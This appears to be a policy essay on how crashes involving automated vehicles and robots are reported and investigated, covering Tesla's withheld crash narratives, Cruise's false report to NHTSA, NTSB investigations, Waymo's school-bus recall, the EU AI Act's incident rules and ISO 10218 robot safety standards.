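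Tesla asks for all three on virtually every driver-assistance report. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has withheld 99.9% of the narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla also files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Much of that share is probably due to how many miles its customers drive with the system on and how much data its cars send back. Still, the public can read the company's account of almost none of these crashes.

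For most of a year, Tesla withheld every narrative from its crash reports on its driverless taxis, while Waymo and the other operators published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that disclosure would help competitors judge its progress. In 2026 it refiled all 17 reports with the narratives visible, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

All 17 crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, with a safety monitor in the car. In seven, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a utility pole or a parked tow truck. One of the other two involved a dog, and the other involved a car reversing the wrong way in a car park. In two of the eight crashes with stationary objects, the driving system had got stuck and a remote worker had taken over. In one,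 the worker drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, and in the other, the worker hit a construction barricade at 9.

While the narratives were confidential, a reader could see that a Tesla had hit a fence but not that a person had been steering it remotely. That information matters to anyone deciding whether to blame the model or the staff. Disclosure also helped Tesla, because many of the crashes were clearly someone else's fault.

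Tesla now publishes crash narratives for the cars it operates, as Waymo does, but still withholds them for the cars its customers drive. This distinction is odd because Tesla usually blames the driver after a driver-assistance crash, and the narrative would include Tesla's account of what the software was doing.

Journalists can recover some of the missing information. Lambert and his colleagues at Electrek look for fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving was on by comparing the city, vehicle, speed and time in the reports with local news stories. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that an investigation of this kind had identified another three. The method can show that the system was on when someone died, but not what the system did.

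### What Cruise told its regulators

A public crash narrative helps only if it is accurate, and Cruise's report on its San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023 was not. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the Cruise car then ran over her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her along the road.

Cruise was close to an integrated firm. It wrote the driving system and ran the taxis, and its majority owner, General Motors, built the cars. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), then in force, required Cruise to report the crash within a day and file an update within ten days.

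Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call the morning after the crash and did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from showing. That afternoon Cruise filed its written report, whose narrative also left out the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, and its update ten days after the crash also omitted the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

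In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless taxis, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service.

| Agency | What it heard from Cruise on 3 October | When it received the full video | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, neither mentioning the dragging | 3 October | $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024, with at least two years of closer reporting |
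| California DMV | By its own account, a video that ended at the first stop | 13 October | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone summary without the dragging | 19 October | Suspended the driverless taxi service, then settled for $112,500 in 2024 |

The DMV said it learned about the car's second movement from another government agency and then had to ask Cruise for the rest of the footage. Cruise said it had shown DMV officials the whole video. Either way, nobody at Cruise had told the officials in words that the car had dragged a woman along the road.

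### The penalties and the outside review

In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Federal prosecutors charged the company but agreed to defer the case for three years, and they can resume it if Cruise breaks the agreement. Cruise had to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating, and noted that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. They announced no charges against individuals.

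The three payments totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise reportedly paid the woman. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more than the payments did. It stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of the DMV's decision, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, less than a month after the deal with prosecutors.

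Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what went wrong. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators on 3 October. Early news coverage had wrongly suggested that the Cruise car hit the woman first, and senior managers were preoccupied with correcting this. In the meetings, staff planned to rely on the video instead of explaining what happened, and when it froze or failed to play, they didn't describe the missing part. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of how open Cruise had to be with the government.

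The law firm Cruise paid to investigate did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive anyone. Ten months later, Cruise admitted a crime that requires intent. These are partly compatible, because the offence covers an intent to influence an investigation, and a company can do that by stressing the other driver's role and leaving out its own. But the firm was likely to be cautious about its client's motives, so its account of who knew what, and when, is more useful than its view of employees' intentions.

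The longer deadline in the current order would not have solved the problem, because Cruise knew the facts on the first night and still left them out of its report ten days later.

### How the omission came to light

Bystanders and rescuers could see the woman trapped under the car, but her position didn't tell them how far it had moved after first stopping. Cruise's cameras had the best record. The omission came to light because Cruise had given one agency the complete video and officials at different agencies talked. A company determined to hide the dragging would not have sent the video to anyone, or would have sent a version that ended at the first stop.

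NHTSA might still have found out, because it can demand records during a defect investigation and the injured woman could have told her lawyers what happened. But an investigator would have to suspect something before asking for the right thirty seconds of footage. The omission was also in the narrative, one of the three entries that companies can ask to keep confidential. If the narrative is public, a witness can notice what is missing from it.

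A separate fleet operator with its own copy of the camera feed would have made the omission riskier. Its staff would have seen the dragging and had little reason to join in a false report to protect another company. Under the current order, the operator would also have to file its own report, because its information was materially different. A parent company like General Motors is a weaker check because it shares the losses if the subsidiary gets into trouble.

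Some commenters in a 2026 consultation asked NHTSA to require independent checks on crash reports, but it refused. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) argues that verification would delay the reports and add to companies' costs, and that the agency already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints from the public. Those sources are good at revealing a crash that a company failed to report, but they are much weaker on what the software did, because the police officer and the journalist usually get that from the company. A cheaper safeguard would be to require the company to attach video from the minute before the crash to the minute after it. In the Cruise case, NHTSA would then have had the contradiction on file from the start.

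### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happen. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider has 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, or 10 if someone died, and can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule is useful when a firm can update all its robots overnight.

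The Act also gives reporting duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. A care home that learns that a robot has seriously injured a resident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The authorities therefore get two accounts, which can contradict each other. If one firm builds the robots and runs the care home, it has both duties, but the authorities get only one account. People who use a robot at home for private purposes are not deployers and have no duty to report.

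Article 73 won't help a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi, because the Act largely leaves cars to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. It also has little practical effect on other machines yet. It formally applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start later. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also agreed that AI in machinery would fall mainly under the EU's machinery rules, so Article 73 may end up covering few robots. The lawyer for the Hungarian woman in the example, whose household robot broke her cheekbone in March 2027, would have no Article 73 report to ask for.

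## Who investigates, and who can order a fix

After a road vehicle crash in the United States, the NTSB has the main responsibility for finding the cause, and NHTSA for making the company change its vehicles. A state can also restrict the company's permit. A fully integrated firm answers to all of them for its model, its cars and its staff.

### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB's roughly 400 employees investigate about 2,000 aviation cases and 500 others each year, according to the agency's *The Party System*. Congress requires the agency to investigate every civil aviation accident, but it can choose which road cases to investigate. It can investigate a road case that involved no death or even a collision if the case raises a significant safety issue.

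With so few staff, the agency relies on outside experts. The investigator in charge invites organisations whose products or employees were involved in the accident, and each one that joins becomes a "party" to the investigation. After an airliner crash, the parties might include the airline, the aircraft maker, the engine maker and the pilots' union. Their engineers work in groups under NTSB staff. Every member signs the group's notes and writes down any objection to them.

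Parties that sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* may not withhold relevant information. Until the board adopts its final report, they may not publish findings or give outsiders their opinion of the cause. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and nobody who represents claimants can take part, which excludes the injured cyclist. In return, a company learns early what went wrong with its product and can start fixing it.

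The parties help establish the facts but do not take part in the analysis, though each can submit its own proposed findings. NTSB staff draft the report, and the agency's five board members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations (NTSB 2024). Philip Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report usually takes 12 to 24 months.

NTSB recommendations are not binding. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the agency urged Tesla and five other carmakers to limit driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for. Tesla had not done so when McGee used Autopilot on Card Sound Road in 2019. Regulators also disregard the agency's advice. Koopman lists six recommendations, going back to 2015, to which NHTSA or its parent department gave a response the NTSB rated unacceptable.

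Federal law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits, so the cyclist's lawyers can't show a jury the finding of probable cause, even if it blames the company. The rule stops the board from acting as a court for civil claims, and it may make companies more willing to cooperate. Courts generally do admit the factual reports by NTSB investigators, which the board puts in a public docket. A company that dislikes the findings can't get a court to review them, according to *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, a note by the plaintiffs' law firm Kreindler.

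### How Tesla lost its place in 2018

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, aged 38, died when his Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation. A week after the crash, Tesla announced that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the collision.

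The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Elon Musk on 6 April to explain the rules, and Musk said Tesla wanted to stay in the investigation. Around 10 April, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued another statement, this time blaming Huang. Sumwalt removed the company the next day. In a letter confirming the decision, the NTSB's *Automobile Crash Investigation* (2018), he called the statement incomplete and objected that it speculated about the cause.

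Tesla said it had withdrawn of its own accord. According to Korosec (2018), in *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency*, Tesla accused the agency of caring more about headlines than safety and complained that the rules would have stopped it from correcting misleading claims about Autopilot for a year or two. A company facing public accusations has some reason to resent a long silence, but Tesla held the car's data, and the family had no data of their own to challenge its account.

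Tesla still had to respond to the NTSB's data requests, and it remained a party to two other investigations. The agency had previously removed the air traffic controllers' union from an investigation in 2009, and UPS and its pilots' union in 2014, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018). In an airliner case, the makers of the aircraft and engines can keep helping investigators after an airline leaves. Tesla had made both the car and Autopilot, so when it left, investigators lost the engineers who knew the system best.

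The NTSB completed its investigation in 2020. It concluded that Autopilot had steered Huang's car out of its lane towards a barrier, that a phone game had probably distracted him, and that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective. Tesla settled with his family in 2024, just before the trial.

### NHTSA's route to a recall

NHTSA's investigators look for defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety. They can open a case in response to drivers' complaints, a company's crash report or a news story.

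| Step | What NHTSA does |
|---|---|
| Defect petition | Decides whether to investigate after a member of the public asks it to |
| Preliminary evaluation | Collects incidents and sends the company questions |
| Engineering analysis | Tests vehicles and studies the suspected defect in more depth |
| Recall request or order | Asks the company to recall the vehicles, and can order it to if it refuses |
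| Recall query | Checks whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles and fixed the problem |
| Audit query | Checks whether a company has met a legal duty, such as certifying a car properly |

Few cases get as far as an order, which the company can fight in court. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and must repair the vehicles for free. Most recalls start this way, though sometimes the company files because NHTSA is already investigating. Cases can also skip steps, as Waymo's did.

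### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and stay stopped until its signals are off. Other states have similar laws. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. When NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, it knew of only this incident, from a news report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other incidents were likely, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

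Waymo described its own response in the recall report that it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Inside Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Monitoring picks up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on | A Waymo passes a bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | Engineers are studying a rise in such events that month | NHTSA opens its evaluation |
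| 30 October | A safety committee approves an urgent software fix | |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches every affected car | Austin's school district records more violations |
| 24 November | | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
| 2 December | A more senior safety board decides on a recall | |
| 3 December | | NHTSA sends a formal request for information |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars | |

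Waymo's explanation of the fault is plausible. It had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August it changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The fix gave priority to staying stopped for the bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault and updated the whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known event. Separate suppliers might have spent much of that time working out whose software was responsible.

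### Who checked the diagnosis

NHTSA's recall form has spaces for the name of an outside component maker and for any manufacturers that bought the faulty part. Waymo left them blank because it had written the software for its own fleet. It also owned every affected car, so it had no customers or dealers to notify. In an ordinary recall, owners receive a letter, and some complain to NHTSA if the repair doesn't work. Waymo's recall had no outside owners who could do this.

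Cameras on Austin's school buses, which film drivers who pass illegally, provided an outside check on Waymo. The school district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 incidents and asking it to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and said its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

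Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those five don't prove that it failed. But incidents continued after the recall, and the district had counted 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

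NHTSA's director of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, asked Waymo whether it would suspend service at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The timing suggests that her questions helped prompt the recall, although Waymo does not mention them in its chronology.

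Waymo also decided what counted as the defect. Its report covers one fault in software released between August and November. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) was much broader. It covered every time a Waymo had passed a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason, and the part remote assistants played.

### One wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" as a fourth human driver went by. The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by another car, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle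 Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

The software had behaved cautiously up to that point, and Waymo's November fix could not have prevented the mistake. The assistant may have misread the picture, or the camera view may have been poor. Waymo may also have been wrong to let one answer override what the car's own sensors detected. To choose between these explanations, investigators need to know what image the assistant saw, how long the assistant had to answer and what training Waymo had given. Waymo can supply all of that itself, unless it uses a contractor for remote assistance, but no other company has a reason to question its explanation.

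The NTSB opened a case on 23 January and named two parties to it, Waymo and the Austin school district. It did not name Jaguar, which built the car, and that is sensible because nobody suspects a brake fault. The district has a strong interest in the outcome and can prove that the bus had its lights on and its stop arms out, but it can't assess Waymo's account of what the software did or why the assistant got it wrong. The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026.

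### Did the recall work?

NHTSA closed its evaluation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to a new or wider recall, but NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed.

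Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this is weaker evidence against Waymo than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the fix had been in place for almost a year when the query opened. A fleet could have more incidents in the longer period even if each car passed buses less often. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays. Outsiders can't calculate a rate because NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

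They would also need to know how often Waymo's cars meet stopped school buses. NHTSA asked for that number in December 2025. Without it, nobody outside Waymo can test its claim to be better than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. People often break this law, as five human drivers did when they passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but one incident is little evidence of how often either Waymo's cars or human drivers do so.

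Whatever the outcome of the query, regulators have known about the school-bus problem for more than a year, and the cars have kept driving in Austin. The school district had asked for a temporary halt at certain hours, which would have protected children during the dispute over the software. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would agree but did not require it to stop.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the day the NTSB opened its Austin case, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. At about 8.30 a.m. she got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran in front of it to cross the road. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, braked but struck her, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services, and the Waymo waited for the police, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle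 Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The Waymo car hit the child where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. At 17 miles per hour, the car would cover that distance in 1.6 seconds. NHTSA is examining whether the car kept to posted limits and took enough care around a school at drop-off time. The agency learned of the crash from Waymo, which reported it the same day and filed a written report five days later (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)).

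The Waymo may have reacted faster than any human could and still have been going too fast for the place. On a dry road, once the brakes engage, a car braking hard needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour and about 1.5 metres from 10. A careful driver who sees a line of cars outside a school in the morning slows down, expecting children to get out.

The two agencies also described the scene slightly differently. In NHTSA's early summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which later had video from a school security camera and the Waymo, described an SUV waiting in the queue. The parties to the NTSB's case are Waymo and the Santa Monica police. The police can help establish where everyone was, but not how the software chose its speed.

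### A state permit as an emergency brake

California acted much faster over a different problem when its DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo pointed out that nobody had crashed or been hurt in the construction zone. The DMV said the cars had kept entering such zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

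California's ban on Waymo using freeways stays until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The ban applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in all its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days after the ban, the company filed two federal recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing the remedy when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

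When a carmaker recalls privately owned cars before it has a remedy, many owners keep driving them. Waymo has a clear advantage here because it runs every car and could take the whole fleet off freeways itself. California could also force it to, because Waymo needs a state permit to operate. The state used the same power against Cruise, and the DMV did not have to prove a defect or wait for an explanation of the cause. A state without a comparable permit system has much less leverage over an operator that refuses to pause. Koopman suggests that states give driverless fleets penalty points, as they do human drivers, and suspend them after too many dangerous violations.

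### Tesla's open cases

NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab is an audit query, which examines whether Tesla complied with the certification rules. The safety standards assume that a car has parts the Cybercab lacks, such as a brake pedal and mirrors. NHTSA wants to know what process and technical data Tesla relied on, and how far the certification depended on Tesla's view that some standards don't apply to a car without those parts. Jaguar certifies the cars it sells to Waymo, but Tesla was certifying a car for its own taxi service while preparing for a launch.

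The other inquiry is at an earlier stage. On 23 September 2026, a member of the public asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, citing three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. By law, the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days, by 21 January 2027, though it has often missed this deadline. The videos may show a few cars speeding, but NHTSA would need Tesla's logs to determine whether the whole fleet does it.

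Both agencies are also looking at the crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, in which a Tesla driver overrode the system with the accelerator and hit a house. The car had gone faster than 70 miles per hour, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). The county's law enforcement officers had already blamed the override, and the NTSB agreed in its preliminary report in July (McClenagan, *Preliminary NTSB findings*, 2026). Their agreement is reassuring, but less so if both relied on the same log from the car. The NTSB has not yet decided on a probable cause.

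NHTSA is studying the Katy crash separately as a special crash investigation, a detailed look at a single accident. The agency has opened nearly 50 such investigations into Teslas with driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

### A finished case: Ford BlueCruise

The NTSB has completed an investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio and killed the Honda's driver. In March, another Ford using it hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. In both crashes, the Ford's data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact.

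The NTSB (2026) announced its findings on 31 March 2026, about two years after the crashes. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to both. It also criticised Ford's design. The cameras that monitored drivers missed some glances away from the road and couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the same line of sight. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and could set the car to go up to 20 miles per hour over the speed limit.

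No federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record crash data, so carmakers often lack the information they need for the crash reports that NHTSA requires. The NTSB therefore addressed its recommendations to NHTSA and the Department of Transportation as well as Ford, calling for performance standards, data recording and better driver monitoring. NHTSA can't easily criticize itself this way through a recall. But none of the three has to act on the recommendations, and other carmakers' customers will keep using systems with similar weaknesses in the meantime.

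Integrated taxi fleets do better on one of these points, the recording of incidents. Waymo can produce video, planned paths and remote-assistance records for an incident in which no car was scratched, while Ford's system left gaps in the data on two fatal crashes. Waymo collects this data mainly because it needs it to run its service. But as *Benavides* showed, collecting data doesn't guarantee that investigators will get it.

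### Dealing with one firm

When a single firm runs the whole system, a regulator can request the records in one letter, as NHTSA did with Waymo in December 2025. Its 12 requests included video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, and renderings of the path the software planned and the movements it predicted for others. NHTSA also asked what part remote assistants played in each incident, and requested every test Waymo had run, including drafts, and any relevant software change planned for the next 120 days. The letter defined "Waymo" to include subsidiaries and contractors. With separate suppliers, the agency would have had to send several letters and match up the answers, and each company could have said that the crucial record belonged to another.

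Much of the letter, however, is a request for Waymo's own opinion on what caused each incident, how the failure happened and how much danger it posed. Investigators can test those answers against the raw data if they have the staff and the time. A second company that knew the system well could tell them where to look, as Volvo did with its simulations after the Uber crash in Tempe.

The NTSB's party system depends on parties with the technical knowledge to examine each other's records. Under a federal regulation that CustomsMobile reprints, the agency may share one party's confidential information with the others, so an engine maker's engineers can examine an airline's maintenance records. In the Austin case, the only party besides Waymo is a school district. The agency could share Waymo's software records with the district, but its bus managers would hardly know what to look for.

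Kreindler points out that the parties to an NTSB investigation are often potential defendants with an interest in steering the findings. But rival suppliers usually want to steer them in different directions, and the NTSB can learn from the disagreement. Even entirely honest Waymo engineers may share their employer's assumptions, including mistaken ones that led to the fault.

Koopman argues for an outside investigation even when the company finds and fixes its own bug, because otherwise the lessons may stay secret and a competitor could repeat the mistake with its own cars. He also questions whether the public should accept a company's word that something is fixed, since by his count Waymo had already failed twice to fix the school-bus problem.

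Britain plans to appoint inspectors for automated vehicles. In the United States, a cheaper improvement would be to let independent software engineers join NTSB investigations in which one company supplied the driving system and ran the service. The NTSB's guidance allows outside consultants only in "extremely rare circumstances", because it expects parties to bring their own specialists. That makes sense for an airliner with a dozen suppliers, but less so when one company does both. Independent experts might be hard to find, because they would need access to trade secrets and could not work for a competitor. But judges already manage similar arrangements when the two sides' experts read source code in a lawsuit.

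## Robot safety standards and the separate roles they assume

No US agency can recall a factory robot the way NHTSA can recall a car. The main safeguard is a voluntary standard, ISO 10218, which divides the work of making a robot safe among the company that builds it, the integrator that installs it and the employer that uses it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in early 2025 after nearly eight years of revision, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American industry group, released the US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06, that October.

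### The manufacturer, the integrator and the user

Part 1 of the standard covers the robot, meaning the arm and its controller. Part 2 covers everything an integrator adds to make the arm do a job: the gripper, the task program, the parts it handles, and the safeguards that protect people. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), the chair of the group that revised the standard explains that an integrator can use scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions, such as a speed limit, instead of a fence. The 2011 edition required only a few robot safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20.

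ISO's standards do not set requirements for users, so the US version has a Part 3 for employers. For the previous edition, the robot trade group RIA, which later became part of A3, published separate guidance for employers (RIA, 2019).

| Role | Main work | Information it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (Part 1) | Designs the arm, the controller and their safety functions | Tells the integrator the load limits, stopping times and how to use the safety functions |
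| Integrator (Part 2) | Assesses the risks of the whole installation, then chooses and tests the safeguards | Gives the user a handbook on the intended use, limits of movement, installation, first set-up and training |
| User (Part 3, US only) | Trains workers, maintains the safeguards and reviews the risks when the work changes | Tells the integrator about the task, the building and the people nearby |

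Manufacturers and integrators also have to plan for different kinds of misuse. According to iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, while ISO describes Part 2 as covering misuse that the integrator could foresee. In the Holbrook case, the builder of the production line could foresee that somebody might climb over one of its walls, but the maker of a robot arm may not know that its customer's factory will have walls.

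These duties depend on the work a company does. Nelson Shea warns that many factories buy equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 then applies to them. An integrated firm likewise must meet the requirements for every role it fills. But it writes the handbook for its own staff, so no other company needs the information or has a reason to question it.

### What another company might notice

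Suppose a manufacturer tells an integrator that its robot arm stops in 0.3 seconds. The integrator installs a floor scanner that stops the arm when somebody comes near. Designers often assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so a worker would cover about 0.5 metres before the arm stopped. The integrator then tests the arm with the real gripper and load and finds that it takes 0.5 seconds to stop, long enough for a worker to cover 0.8 metres. It moves the scanner's boundary out and asks the manufacturer for an explanation. The integrator has good reason to run the test, because an injured worker could sue it for relying on the wrong number.

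The employer can make a similar check when it takes over the installation. Its safety staff can open each door to see which machines stop, and it can withhold payment until the integrator fixes any problems. According to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, the employer's responsibilities include ensuring that the integrator has delivered a safe system.

Handovers between companies sometimes fail. Several companies contributed to the line that killed Wanda Holbrook, and none of them made sure that opening a door stopped the robots in the neighbouring zones. A contractor that wants more business from a customer may also avoid asking awkward questions.

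An integrated firm can run all the same tests, and its installers may get better data from the arm's designers than an outside company would. But one manager may be responsible for both the test and the launch date. Testing laboratories and insurers can still provide outside checks if the firm uses them, and so can a business customer. When Figure's robots work at BMW, BMW is still the user and can refuse a robot its own safety staff distrust. If Tesla put its humanoid, Optimus, to work in its own factories, Tesla would be manufacturer, integrator and user. In a home, the user is a family that has a handbook but cannot test what is in it.

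A general-purpose robot also fits poorly with the idea of a single handover. An integrator normally assesses a known task, such as moving bins from a shelf to a conveyor. A robot that follows spoken instructions can get a new task at any time, and an assessment of moving bins reveals little about the risks of handling a pan of boiling water. An update can also change how the robot does its old tasks. A separate integrator could insist on hearing about updates before they reach its customers, whereas an integrated firm has to start a new assessment on its own initiative.

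### How far the standards bind

R15.06 is not law in the United States. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, lists it among industry standards that are "NOT OSHA regulations", but its manual for inspectors draws on such standards. OSHA can also penalise employers for exposing workers to recognised hazards, and a published standard is good evidence that the industry recognised the hazard. The duty to protect workers from these hazards falls on employers, so a robot maker owes it only to its own workers. Many factories write the standard into purchase contracts, which makes it binding on their suppliers.

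In injury cases, American courts usually let both sides use industry standards as evidence. A company that skipped a test in Part 2 will have trouble persuading jurors that it was careful. Following every clause gives a company a good argument but not a complete defence, because the jury can decide that the standard required too little. Most of the 160 members of Nelson Shea's group came from industry, so a plaintiff's lawyer can present the standard as the minimum that robot companies were willing to accept. Pennsylvania is an exception. In 2023 its Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of evidence that a scaffold maker had complied with industry standards in a strict liability case.

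The edition of the standard also matters. Nelson Shea expects the 2011 version to remain in use until about spring 2027, and she says every manufacturer has gaps to close before then. A robot sold in 2024 could hardly have violated a requirement that ISO published in 2025, though an injured person could still argue that a safer design was feasible at the time of sale. In a case against an integrated firm, the injured person's lawyer can use all three parts of R15.06 without first working out which company was responsible for which clause.

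### Limits on force and pressure

A robot without a fence can protect people by stopping before it reaches them, or by moving so gently that a collision does little harm. The limits for gentle contact come from ISO/TS 15066. ISO published that document in 2016 and has now added its rules for robots working near people to ISO 10218. The pressure limits are based on tests at the University of Mainz, in which 100 healthy adults reported when increasing pressure on different parts of the body began to hurt.

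The limits depend on whether the person can move away. If the robot presses a worker's chest against a wall, it may apply up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. If it bumps into her and she can recoil, the limit doubles to 280 newtons. The limits for the head are lower, at 130 newtons for the forehead and 65 for the face, and they do not double when she can recoil.

An integrator has to turn these forces into a speed. The calculation treats the body as a spring. In a collision, the energy of the movement between robot and person, ½μv², goes into compressing the spring, which takes F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the maximum speed:

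v = F/√(μk)

- v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
- F is the force limit for the part of the body, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre.
- μ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, in kilograms: μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R). Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part, and m_R is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole mass of its load.

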